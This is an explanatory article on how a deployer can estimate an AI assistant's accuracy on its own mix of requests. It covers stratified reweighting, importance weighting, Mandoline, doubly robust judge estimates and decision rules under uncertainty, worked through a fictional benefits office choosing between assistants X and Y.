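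Comparing a model's abilities with a new task's demands gives a rough prediction of how well the model will do. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. Typical items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demand levels of 2, 1 and 0, and the model solved 90.5% of them. On OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, it solved 13.3%. Both benchmarks are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, so a deployer would learn little from a published row labelled "reasoning". None of the 20 benchmarks measured what its designers claimed without also making substantial other demands.

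Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for each language model to estimate the probability that the model will succeed on an item from the item's 19 numbers. They measured how often the forest gave a solved item a higher probability than a failed one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the published average also scores exactly 0.5 because it gives every item the same probability. The forests scored about 0.84 on items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. Their predicted probabilities differed from the observed success rates by an average of 1, 2 and 4 percentage points respectively. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but slightly worse, at 0.79, on new ones.

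A deployer can rate a request without knowing the right answer. If the provider of X had published its results on these rated items, the office could have a language model rate last year's emails and then predict X's accuracy on them. So far Zhou and colleagues have shown this only for benchmark items, and on a new benchmark the predictor still puts about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. They also excluded tasks with long answers or several acceptable ones, which would rule out much of an office's correspondence. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The best models already succeeded fairly often at level 5, so testing today's systems will require harder items and higher levels.

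### Searching for weak strata

All these methods start from a list of conditions, and the list may omit the one that matters. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes slice finding as the automatic search for groups of data on which a model does badly. Some programs try many combinations of recorded properties, and newer ones use a language model to read the failures and propose explanations.

The more properties a program checks, the more patterns it will find by luck. If an evaluator checks 40 properties that have nothing to do with a system's errors, and accepts any difference that would arise by chance at most 5% of the time, an average of two will pass. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 87%.

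Searches by language models can do far worse. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied searches for patterns in model behaviour generally, not only errors. With existing methods, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false on average. They then spent half of the queries on finding candidates and half on testing each candidate with new queries, and they required stronger evidence when there were more candidates. This brought the false share close to their 10% target, but the searches also found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

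An evaluator with a fixed set of items can hold some back to check whether a difference found on the others recurs. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure for this called JANUS. The auditor lists yes/no properties of the items before looking at the errors. On one half of the items, JANUS compares error rates with and without each property, then shuffles the yes/no labels many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. If the real difference stands out from the shuffled ones, JANUS tests the property on the held-out half, where the same group must again have the higher error rate, by at least ten percentage points.

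In a test on 160 questions about linked tables, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% of the questions with long chains of lookups wrong, against 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others. The three largest differences in the first half shrank in the held-out half, and the three smallest grew. This is expected when luck contributes to the ranking, so a report should give the held-out figure for a stratum where the model does poorly.

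Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that any pattern a method reported would be false. In a set-up with 41 candidate properties, JANUS picked at least one property in 23.0% of runs, and at least one survived the held-out check in 8.5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, picked at least one in only 4.6% of runs, and at least one survived the check in 1.4%. Checking against held-out items therefore reduced false reports for both methods.

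With so few items, the check also rejects most real patterns. JANUS confirmed no patterns in samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. In simulations with similar sample sizes, it detected a true difference of 15 points less than a tenth of the time, and its detection rate reached about 80% only when the difference was 36 to 47 points. So an audit that finds no weak strata in a small test is poor evidence that there are none.

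The fictional test is larger, but its rare strata are still small. X scores 40% on multi-step cases and 90% on everything else, and a 50-point difference would almost certainly show up again in a held-out half of 25 multi-step cases. If X's true accuracy on multi-step cases were 80%, the standard error in that half would be 8 points, and the check could easily miss the 10-point difference. Small groups are a known weakness of these searches. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), which deals with models that predict patients' risks, recommends dropping the smallest discovered groups step by step to see whether the overall pattern holds.

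## How can a deployer reweight published results to local conditions?

If a provider publishes a stratified report, with the accuracy and number of items in each stratum, a deployer can reweight the results by averaging the accuracies again, with each stratum weighted by its share of the deployer's own cases. Pollsters do much the same when too few young people answer a survey and they give each young respondent more weight.

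### The procedure

1. Take the definitions of the strata from the published report and write a rule for sorting local requests by them.
2. Draw a random sample of past requests, covering every channel and season, and sort it. Keep a separate pile for requests that fit no stratum.
3. Multiply the system's published accuracy in each stratum by the local share of that stratum, and add up the results.
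4. Work out the margin of error. One part comes from the limited number of test items and another from the limited sample of requests.

The first step needs care because some requests, such as a multi-step case written in Polish, could fit in two groups. If the provider counted such cases under D, the office has to do so too. Otherwise its shares and the published accuracies will refer to different groups.

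Suppose the benefits office's shares come from a random sample of 200 of last year's requests. The table breaks down the office's estimate of 75.5% for assistant X.

| Stratum | Test items | Local share (q) | Weight of each item (q/p) | X's accuracy | Points towards the estimate | Standard error of those points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: simple, English | 600 | 30% | 0.5 | 95% | 28.5 | 0.27 |
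| B: forms | 200 | 20% | 1 | 90% | 18.0 | 0.42 |
| C: other languages | 150 | 30% | 2 | 70% | 21.0 | 1.12 |
| D: multi-step | 50 | 20% | 4 | 40% | 8.0 | 1.39 |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | | | 75.5 | 1.85 |

The last column combines as a sum of squares. With n(s) items in stratum s,

standard error² = Σ q(s)² × a(s) × [1 − a(s)] / n(s)

With the office's shares, the formula gives a standard error of 1.85 points, so the 95% interval for X runs from about 72% to 79%. With the test's own shares, the standard error is 0.95 points. The reweighted estimate is less precise than the published score because it relies heavily on a few items. Just 50 test items represent a fifth of the office's work, and they account for more than half of the squared standard error.

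A common summary of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of items drawn directly from the local mix that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights of the 1,000 items add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,750, so the effective sample size is about 571. The effective sample size always equals the number of items divided by 1 + χ², where χ² is the distance between the two mixes used in the covariance formula, here 0.75. This formula assumes that results vary equally in every stratum. But X's results vary most in C and D, the strata that gain weight, so the reweighted result is only as precise as one from a test of about 420 items in the office's own mix.

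Y's estimate is 82.2%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, Y's lead of 6.7 points has a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval from about 2 to 12 points. The interval would be narrower if X and Y tended to fail on the same items. A provider or evaluator could check this from the item-by-item results.

### Errors in the local shares

The office's shares come from only 200 requests, and another 200 would give slightly different ones. With m requests in the sample, this adds

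[Σ q(s) × a(s)² − (Σ q(s) × a(s))²] / m

to the squared standard error. For X the extra error is 1.4 points, which raises the total from 1.85 to 2.3. With only 50 sorted requests the total would be 3.4 points, and with 1,000 it would be just under 2. After the first few hundred requests, further sorting hardly helps, because the 50 multi-step test items limit the precision. The error in the shares matters less for the choice between X and Y. It raises the standard error of Y's lead from 2.5 to 2.7 points.

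A larger sample doesn't reduce the error from sorting mistakes. If staff file a quarter of the multi-step cases as simple questions because nobody notices the missing fact, the estimated share of D drops to 15% and the estimate for X rises to 78.25%. Two people can sort the same 50 requests separately to see how often they disagree, but both may overlook the same missing facts.

### Partial pooling for small strata

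A result from very few items depends heavily on luck. Partial pooling moves it part of the way towards the average of related strata:

pooled accuracy = λ × own accuracy + (1 − λ) × group average

λ = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the stratum's own result, and τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across strata. A stratum's estimate stays close to its own result if it has many items and moves further towards the average if it has few. Keller and colleagues' mixed models treat question difficulty in a similar way.

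Suppose the provider splits the multi-step cases into ten subjects with five items each, and X gets one of the five disability cases right, or 20%. The average for the ten subjects is 40%, and SE is about 22 points. If true accuracy varies by about 10 points from subject to subject, λ is 0.17 and the pooled estimate for disability is 37%. If it varies by 20 points, λ is 0.45 and the estimate is 31%. An office whose multi-step cases all concern disability would expect X's overall accuracy to be 71.5% using the raw result, 74.8% using the first pooled estimate, and 73.7% using the second.

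Pooling reduces the average error across strata, but it can also hide a real weakness. If X solves only a fifth of disability cases, the raw figure was right and pooling made it less accurate. The analyst also has to estimate τ, and ten groups of five items give only a rough estimate. Pooling is hardly worthwhile for the four original strata, because their accuracies differ so much that λ is about 0.93 even for D, whose 40% would rise by about two points.

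### The two assumptions

Reweighting works only if every kind of request the office receives also occurs in the test, a condition called overlap. If 5% of the office's requests were photographs of handwritten letters and the test had none, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero, so the office could estimate results only for the other 95%.

It also requires stable conditional performance, which means X must be as accurate on each kind of request in the office as in the test. This can fail even if X would answer any given request equally well in both places, because the mix of requests within a broad stratum can differ. Suppose that 100 of the 150 items in C are in Spanish and 50 in Zulu, and that X gets 80% of the Spanish ones and 50% of the Zulu ones right, which gives the published 70%. If all of the office's other-language requests are in Zulu, its estimate of 75.5% is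 6 points too high. Narrower strata would make this assumption safer, but each would have fewer items, and some local conditions might have none.

### Importance weighting from unlabelled records

When the evaluator publishes every test item with the system's result on it, an office can weight individual items without sorting anything into strata. This method, importance weighting, goes back to a 1952 paper on survey sampling by Horvitz and Thompson. Each test item's weight is how common such items are among local requests, divided by how common they are in the test. The local requests don't need verified answers.

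When every email is different, analysts can't count how common each one is, so they often train a classifier to tell test items from local requests. Suppose the office mixes the 1,000 test items with 1,000 of its own requests, and 50 of the test items and 200 of the office requests are multi-step cases. A good classifier then gives any multi-step case an 80% chance of coming from the office. The odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4, which is the weight in the table. Other methods estimate the weights directly, for example by choosing weights that make the averages of many features match in the two sets.

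A classifier can use any difference between real emails and test items, including differences that may not affect whether X answers correctly. For example, real emails have greetings and signatures, and test items usually don't. A classifier that picks this up will separate the two sets almost perfectly, so nearly every test item will get a weight close to zero, and the few that look like emails will get very large weights. If one item carries half of the total weight, the effective sample size cannot be more than four.

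In *Mandoline*, Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the problem by adding an irrelevant feature to simulated data. Every local case had the feature, but only a small fraction of test cases did. As that fraction fell, the classifier method's error grew larger than the difference between the two populations that it was supposed to correct. High-dimensional data such as text and images make the problem worse, because they contain more irrelevant differences and because the ratio is hard to estimate well over so many features.

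### Mandoline

Chen and colleagues solve this by letting the user decide which differences matter. The user writes slicing functions, which are yes/no rules that a program applies to each labelled test item and each unlabelled local record. A rule can read existing information, such as the language of a message, or use a rough test, such as looking for the word "not" to find negated sentences. Slices can overlap, unlike strata, and the rules can misclassify some items.

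The program then compares the slices instead of the full text. It gives each test item the weight

w = exp(δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₖgₖ) / constant

where gᵢ is +1 if the item is in slice i and −1 if it is not. When the rules are accurate, the best values of δ are those that make the weighted share of each slice in the test equal to its share in the local records. Ten slices can combine in 1,024 ways, but the formula needs only ten values of δ. The user can also link pairs of slices that tend to occur together, which adds one value for each pair. If the office used its four strata as the slices, it would get back the weights 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. For an unreliable rule, the user can supply a small table of how often its yes and no answers are right, and the program takes this into account. It estimates the weights on one half of the test items and the accuracy on the other half.

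Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is no larger than the sum of three parts. The first comes from relevant differences that no slice captures, and the second comes from wrong beliefs about how reliable the slices are. The third comes from chance and is the only part that more test data reduces. It grows with the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of test items.

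They tested the method in cases where they knew the true accuracy on the target data. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points.

| Task and shift | Slices | No adjustment | Classifier weights | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (ResNet-50 models): blurry images rise from 1% to 30% | A label for blur | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Toxic comments: different shares of comments mentioning eight identity groups | Labels for the groups | 1.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
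| Logical relation between two sentences, three answers: from one genre to many | The model's answers and confidence | 6.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| The same, with two answers | The same | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

The reported gain of up to three times in accuracy comes from the test on faces, which was very favourable because the researchers created the shift by changing the share of blurry images and then used the blur label as the only slice. On the comments, weights from an ordinary classifier did better than Mandoline. When Chen and colleagues replaced the identity group labels with crude keyword rules, such as searching for "man" or "men", the error was still only 0.10 points.

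The sentence pairs are closer to a deployer's situation, because nobody knew all the ways the two collections differed. Mandoline roughly halved the unadjusted error, while on the two-answer version every rival method did worse than no adjustment. Mandoline also ranked the eight models correctly except for the order of the top three, whose true accuracies were within about one point of each other.

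Poorly chosen slices can still leave large errors. In a harder test, the target sentences reused words from each other in ways designed to mislead models. With one slice for shared words, Mandoline's estimate was off by 16.9 points. Adding slices for negation, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding the classifier's output as a slice reduced it to 0.6. A deployer cannot tell from unlabelled records whether its estimate is off by closer to 17 points or 1, so it still needs to check some local answers. To use slices based on the model's confidence, it also needs to run the model on the local records and have access to the model's probabilities.

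### What researchers have built since

Later methods mostly try to reduce how much a deployer must know in advance about what changed. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) estimates accuracy on unlabelled data and, when only a few features have shifted, identifies which ones. It reports error estimates 30–70% better than those of earlier methods. The closest of these, SEES, also used importance weights. Such methods still need some assumption about what stays the same, because unlabelled records cannot determine the system's accuracy if the local data can differ from the test data in arbitrary ways.

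*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most methods assume the change has a single kind of cause. It covers cases where the population changes and the data develop faults at the same time. In the benefits office, for example, more claimants might write in other languages in the same month that a new web form starts dropping the date of birth. Reweighting can adjust for the languages, but the missing dates may make X less accurate in every stratum.

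A deployer can also correct only partly for the shift, which makes the estimate steadier but leaves some bias. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) combines versions of a prediction model that correct for the shift to different degrees. The paper is about fitting models rather than evaluating them, but evaluation involves the same trade-off. If the benefits office used the square roots of its weights, the standard error for X would fall from 1.85 to 1.3 points, but the estimate would be 82.4% instead of 75.5%. A partial correction is more sensible when the local mix is close to the test mix or when the weights are based on very little data.

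### A doubly robust estimator for automated judges

Many requests have no single correct answer, so evaluators ask people to rate the system's replies. Human ratings are expensive, and an office is unlikely to have any for its own requests. It could ask a language model to rate the replies instead, perhaps as a person of a given age or background would. These "persona" ratings are cheap but often differ from the ratings people would give.

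Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine the two kinds of evidence. They train a model on the rated source data to predict human ratings, using the persona rating as one of its inputs, and apply it to the local replies. They then check its errors on the source data, weighted to resemble the local population:

estimate = average predicted rating on local replies + weighted average of (human rating − predicted rating) on source replies

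Suppose the model predicts that people would find 80% of X's replies to local requests helpful. On the human-rated replies, after weighting, the share people actually found helpful is 5 points lower than the model predicted. Subtracting those 5 points gives an estimate of 75% for the office.

If the prediction model is right, the second term averages zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the second term measures the prediction model's average error on the local population and cancels it. Statisticians therefore call the estimator doubly robust. In practice both the model and the weights will be somewhat wrong, and the condition for valid confidence intervals is that the product of their errors shrinks fast enough as the data grow. Moderately good weighting and prediction models can together satisfy this condition.

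The weights also account for raters who drop out. If half of the older raters don't finish, each older rater who does finish counts double. Estimating the two adjustments separately and dividing one by the other gives unstable results for text, so Guerdan and colleagues estimate the combined weight directly.

The tests used simulated data and two partly simulated sets of real conversations, PRISM and DICES. On PRISM, where ratings run from 1 to 100, reweighting alone missed the true average by 25.5 points. The plain average of the source ratings was off by only 1.3 points, and the doubly robust estimate by 0.46. The weighting model represented each conversation as 15 numbers derived from its text, so this is an example of how importance weighting with many features can make an estimate less accurate than no weighting.

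The 95% intervals of the doubly robust method contained the true value 93% of the time on PRISM and 86% on DICES. Intervals from the method in *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025), which mainly assumes that the rated and unrated data come from the same population, contained it 66% and 40% of the time. At 86%, the interval misses the true value about one time in seven instead of one in twenty, so an office should treat it as too narrow. The PRISM experiment used ratings from GPT-5 in place of human ones, and all the results assume that the same kind of rater would judge the same reply the same way in both populations. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) combines predictions and weighted labels in a similar way to estimate a classifier's performance in the unlabelled population.

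### Predicting a ranking from local prompts

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) predict how models will rank on each prompt instead of using fixed strata. Their data are visitors' votes on LMArena, then known as Chatbot Arena, where only 0.6% of prompts were queries in the database language SQL. A stable ranking for SQL alone would take 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such prompts, which they estimate would require around a million votes across all prompts. A narrower category would require even more.

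The ordinary leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model m a single strength θ(m). The chance that a visitor prefers model B's answer to model A's is σ[θ(B) − θ(A)], where σ is the logistic function. Frick and colleagues let the strengths depend on the prompt. They took small language models, replaced the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a strength for each of 130 models, and trained them on up to 1.5 million votes. Votes on one prompt affect the estimated strengths on related prompts, much as in partial pooling, but nobody has to define the groups.

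An organisation can feed in its past prompts, average the predicted win probabilities for each pair of models across those prompts, and fit one leaderboard to the averages. Each past prompt gets equal weight, so the leaderboard reflects the local mix without an explicit estimate of q.

On 41,507 votes that the researchers had held back, the method predicted outcomes much better than the ordinary leaderboard did. Its improvement over the leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's improvement over treating all outcomes as equally likely. The researchers also built a router that sends each prompt to the model the method predicts will do best. In January 2025 the router took first place on the site, 25 points ahead of the previous leader.

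For a benefits office, the main weakness is that the votes record which answer a visitor preferred, and a visitor may prefer a friendly, confident letter that gets the claimant's entitlement wrong. The votes also come from the site's own users, so the method needs overlap and stable conditional performance, just as reweighting does. If few visitors asked about housing benefit, the predictions for such prompts are extrapolated from other subjects. A model outside the 130 has no predicted strength until people have voted on its answers and someone has retrained the system. An office could still use such a ranking to decide which few systems to test.

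### Composite scores for a bank

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, uses public results for a similar purpose at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Testing every new model internally would be slow, partly because each provider must first pass security and supplier checks. The July 2026 paper covers 288 models and 452 public benchmarks. It maps the benchmarks to the 41 broad work activities in O\*NET, and those activities to 38 areas of banking, such as payments or customer management.

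Each benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers from 0 to 1, which measure how widely the ten best recent models' scores are spread, how many recent models have a score, and how new those models are. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054. Within each work activity, every pair of models is then compared on every benchmark they share. The model with the higher score gains rating points, as in chess, and ratings change more on benchmarks with more weight. The final ratings have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The score for an area of banking is by default a plain average of the ratings for its activities.

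These weights depend on how useful a benchmark is for separating leading models, whereas reweighting uses the bank's mix of work. A narrow compliance test that few providers report gets a low weight even if compliance is most of a team's work, a limitation that Hudson acknowledges. The ratings also ignore the size of a win. If the four strata of the benefits test were four benchmarks of equal weight, X and Y would each win two and come out about level, even though Y wins by 12 and 30 points and X by only 7 and 4.

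Some benchmarks count several times, and the average benchmark counts under nearly four activities. Hudson notes that nothing in the method prevents this and gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The text places MMLU under three activities, but the full list in the appendix places it under at least ten. The score for business analysis averages six activities, and MMLU appears in five of them. MMLU has little weight today because the leading models all score above 90%, but its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, appears in the same five.

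MMLU-Pro counts toward five of the six ratings, so a model that does unusually well on it, whether through skill, luck or having seen the questions in training, gains in all five. If the six ratings had independent errors, their average would have a standard error 59% smaller than that of a single rating. If five of them shared exactly the same error, the reduction would be only 15%. The true figure lies between the two, since each activity also draws on other benchmarks. An analyst could limit the problem by dividing a benchmark's weight among the activities it appears in.

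Some areas of banking also share activities. Trade banking and wholesale trading are both scored on a single activity, analysing data, so every model has the same score in both. The 87 benchmarks for that activity include a few on finance and many mathematics competitions. Product-specific fulfilment is scored only on "assisting and caring for others", for which the benchmarks include two versions of a medical test. Seventeen of the 41 activities, including negotiating and coaching, have no benchmarks, so the overlap assumption fails for any work that depends on them.

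Hudson found that the exact weights had little effect on the rankings, with rank correlations above 0.90 across four weighting schemes. However, all four schemes used the same benchmarks and the same mapping to banking work, and the paper does not compare the scores with results on a bank's own tasks. Hudson recommends using the scores only to draw up a shortlist, followed by a test written for the particular use. The method allows a bank to bring the scores closer to its own work by replacing the equal activity weights with each activity's share of that work. The result would still be a relative rating, so the bank could not use it to estimate how many requests a model will get right.

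## What can a deployer conclude without knowing the local mix?

An office that doesn't know its own mix can still use a stratified report to find bounds on its expected accuracy, meaning the lowest and highest values consistent with what it knows. Expected accuracy is an average of the published stratum accuracies, weighted by the office's mix, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them or higher than the highest. For X, the bounds are 40%, if every request is a multi-step case, and 95%, if every request is a simple question in English. For Y, they are 70% and 88%. Like reweighting, these bounds assume overlap and stable conditional performance.

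The office can't choose an assistant from the bounds alone, because X is 7 points better if all requests are simple questions and Y is 30 points better if all are multi-step cases. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. The economist Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree nobody should pick a dominated option. But neither assistant dominates the other here, and he regards choosing between undominated options as the hard part. There are several rules for doing so, and he says the most anyone can claim for a choice made with them is that it is reasonable, not optimal.

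### Four rules for an office that knows nothing

| Rule | What the office compares | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the published average | Accuracy on the test mix | 87.5% | 85.8% | X |
| Equal weights | Plain average of the four strata | 73.75% | 81.5% | Y |
| Best worst case (maximin) | Lowest accuracy under any mix | 40% | 70% | Y |
| Smallest maximum regret (minimax regret) | Largest shortfall behind the other assistant under any mix | 30 points | 7 points | Y |

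The published average is a sensible estimate for a benefits office that knows nothing about its own mix, if the evaluator drew the test items from the requests of many such offices. But often nobody chose the test mix to match any workload. Koyejo (2026) points out that a plain average over items implicitly treats every item as equally valuable.

Medicine has a similar dispute. A doctor may have a reliable risk figure for a broad group of patients and also know something about a particular patient that the figure leaves out. Psychologists have found that doctors who adjust the figure by their own judgement tend to predict worse than the figure alone, and advise doctors not to adjust it. Manski (2018), in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment*, accepts the finding but not the advice. The patient's risk could be any value within the bounds, and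 he sees no basis in decision theory for singling out the group figure. The same objection applies to an office that assumes its mix matches the test mix. If the office is wrong, it could lose up to 30 points by choosing X.

**Equal weights.** An office willing to put probabilities on the possible mixes needs only the average share it expects for each stratum, because accuracy is a weighted sum of the shares. If it has no reason to expect more of one kind of request than another, the average shares are equal and it should choose Y. But the result can depend on how the evaluator drew the strata. If the report had split simple English questions into six subjects with the same accuracy in each, X would be ahead by 85.6% to 85.1%.

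A deployer that can at least describe its work may be able to improve on equal weights. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) proposes a method for choosing between models that handle images and text when the user has only a written description of the new task. The method calculates how far each model falls behind the best one on each known task, then averages these shortfalls, giving more weight to tasks whose descriptions are more similar to the new one. If shortfalls are measured in points of accuracy, averaging them ranks models in the same order as averaging accuracy with the same weights, because every model is compared with the same best score on each task. Any improvement over a plain average must then come from the weights.

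The **best worst case** rule favors Y, with which the office can expect at least 70% accuracy whatever its claimants ask. That could matter if a bad result would do serious harm. The usual complaint is that the rule is too cautious, and Manski himself says it has a "deserved reputation for conservatism". An office that follows it acts as though every request were a multi-step case and ignores the other 950 test items. In 1951, Hurwicz suggested a compromise, a weighted average of the worst and best cases. X wins by that rule only if the office gives the best case more than 81% of the weight.

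The rule can also fail when one condition is hard for every system. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which someone must guess a number, choosing either 0.3 or 0.6, and is scored by squared error. In one condition the number is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so even the best possible guess has an average squared error of 0.25.

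| Guess | Error in the easy condition | Error in the hard condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

By the worst-case rule, 0.6 is better because its largest error is 0.26 instead of 0.29. However, it lowers the error by only 0.03 in the hard condition and raises it by 0.21 in the easy one.

The **minimax regret** rule chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse the chosen option does than the best option available in the same situation. In the guessing example, the maximum regret is 0.03 for the guess of 0.3 and 0.21 for the guess of 0.6, so the rule favours 0.3. The statistician Savage proposed it in 1951 in a review of a book by Wald, who had studied the worst-case rule. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, criticise judging prediction systems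 by their score on one test set, because the population that matters may differ from the one the test data came from. They would compare systems across all the populations considered possible, and they find minimax regret particularly appealing because an option with a small maximum regret is close to the best in every one of them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a stronger result for AI agents that act in a range of environments. A policy is within a given margin of the best under every possible mix of environments if and only if its maximum expected regret is within that margin of the lowest achievable. This holds only where a single policy can do best in every environment. The office has no such option, since choosing Y could still leave it 7 points below the best choice.

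The main weakness of minimax regret is that a third option can change the choice between the other two. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with these errors:

| System | Error in condition 1 | Error in condition 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | Just over 0.5 | 0.4 | Just over 0.5 |

The third system is almost as good as the second in condition 1 and much better in condition 2, but the second has the smallest maximum regret. The third wins under the worst-case rule, and Agarwal and Zhang call it arguably the right choice. If the first system left the market, the third would then have the smallest maximum regret, even though neither it nor the second had changed. An office comparing several products should check whether its choice depends on a product it would never buy.

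For X and Y, the worst-case rule and minimax regret lead to the same choice, but both give full weight to mixes that no real office is likely to have, such as one where every request is a multi-step case. The office can avoid being too cautious by ruling out such mixes before it applies either rule.

### What rough shares can settle

Suppose the staff agree that multi-step cases make up between 10% and 30% of requests and requests in other languages at least 20%, but they cannot say how the rest divides between simple questions and forms. Because accuracy is a weighted sum of the shares, its highest and lowest values must occur among the six extreme mixes that these limits allow.

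| Extreme mix | X | Y | Y's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 20% C, 10% D | 84.5% | 85.0% | 0.5 |
| 70% B, 20% C, 10% D | 81.0% | 83.6% | 2.6 |
| 90% C, 10% D | 67.0% | 80.8% | 13.8 |
| 50% A, 20% C, 30% D | 73.5% | 81.4% | 7.9 |
| 50% B, 20% C, 30% D | 71.0% | 80.4% | 9.4 |
| 70% C, 30% D | 61.0% | 78.4% | 17.4 |

X's accuracy lies between 61% and 84.5% and Y's between 78.4% and 85%. The two ranges overlap, and someone who saw only the ranges might conclude that X could be up to 6.1 points ahead, with X at 84.5% and Y at 78.4%. But X reaches 84.5% when most requests are simple, and Y drops to 78.4% when none are. The office has one mix, and both assistants face it. Y's lead under that mix is

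Y's lead = −7 × q(A) − 4 × q(B) + 12 × q(C) + 30 × q(D)

and it lies between 0.5 and 17.4 points for every mix the staff consider possible. Y therefore dominates X, and all the mix-based rules agree once the office applies them to the permitted mixes only. It can settle the comparison even though it doesn't know either assistant's accuracy to within 6 points.

Staff can do this check by hand for other minimum shares. If c and d are the lowest believable shares of C and D, Y's smallest possible lead is 19c + 37d − 7 points. An office that is sure at least 19% of its requests are multi-step cases can choose Y without knowing anything else. If at least 20% of requests are in other languages, the minimum for multi-step cases could drop to about 8.7% before X might be ahead. The staff should therefore check whether they are really sure of 10%. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible,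 which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

The accuracies in the table are also estimates. If the errors for X and Y are independent, the smallest lead, 0.5 points, has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Ruling out mixes removes the uncertainty about shares, but the sampling error from using 1,000 test items remains. If the true mix were 70% A, 20% C and 10% D, the data would barely distinguish the two assistants, though the office would lose little by choosing the wrong one.

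Rough knowledge won't always settle the matter. Manski considers a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient at risk of breast cancer and treating her aggressively. The doctor doesn't need to know the exact risk, only whether it is above a threshold:

threshold = L₀ / (L₀ + L₁)

L₀ is the loss from aggressively treating someone who would have stayed healthy, and L₁ is the loss from only monitoring someone who becomes ill. If every possible risk is on the same side of the threshold, the decision is clear. If the threshold is inside the range of possible risks, the worst-case rule means deciding as if the risk were the highest in the range, and minimax regret means deciding as if it were the midpoint.

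The same calculation works for an office that handles only simple English questions and multi-step cases. Choosing Y loses 7 points on simple questions and choosing X loses 30 on multi-step cases, so the threshold is 7/37, or 18.9% multi-step cases. Suppose the share is between 5% and 25%. The midpoint, 15%, is below the threshold, so minimax regret favours X, which could trail by at most 2.25 points, while Y could trail by 5.15. Under the worst-case rule, the office would plan for 25% and choose Y, which would score 83.5% against 81.25% for X. Excessive caution is a strong objection here, since the office would accept a possible loss of 5.15 points to avoid one of 2.25. It might still prefer Y if falling below some level of accuracy would be much worse than losing a few points above it.

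### From a group average to an unreported subgroup

A deployer often needs a result for a narrower group of requests than any in the report. Suppose 50 of the 150 items in C concern appeals against a decision, and the report gives only X's accuracy on C as a whole, 70%. X answered 105 of the 150 items correctly. At most 100 of those can be from the items that don't concern appeals, so X got at least 5 of the 50 appeals right, and it may have got all 50. Its accuracy on appeals is therefore between 10% and 100%.

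The sociologists Duncan and Davis described this reasoning in 1953. If a is the accuracy of the whole group and r is the subgroup's share of it, then

lowest possible subgroup accuracy = [a − (1 − r)] / r

highest possible subgroup accuracy = a / r

with any result below 0 or above 100% cut off there. The lowest value is above zero only if the subgroup's share is larger than the group's error rate. With an error rate of 30% in C, a subgroup that makes up a quarter of C could have any accuracy at all. High published accuracies are more informative. A subgroup that makes up a tenth of A, where X gets 95% right, must have an accuracy of at least 50%.

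Public health data often have the same gap. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) gives the example of records that contain a population's rates of liver cirrhosis and obesity, but not the rate of cirrhosis among obese people. Manski applies the formula to a woman of 40 whose lifetime risk of breast cancer, according to a standard US calculator, is 9.0%. The calculator does not account for alcohol, and about 3.4% of women are heavy drinkers. For a woman who isn't a heavy drinker, the bounds are 5.8% to 9.3%. For a heavy drinker they are 0% to 100%, because the group is so small that any rate within it is consistent with the 9.0% average.

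Even if C had a million items, its 70% average would be consistent with any score from 10% to 100% on appeals. Manski calls this an identification problem, as distinct from sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate. To narrow the bounds, the office needs further assumptions or a different kind of data, such as a separate score for appeals.

| What the office assumes, adding each line to those above it | X's accuracy on appeals |
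|---|---|
| Only the published 70% and the one-third share | 10–100% |
| Appeals are no easier than the rest of C | 10–70% |
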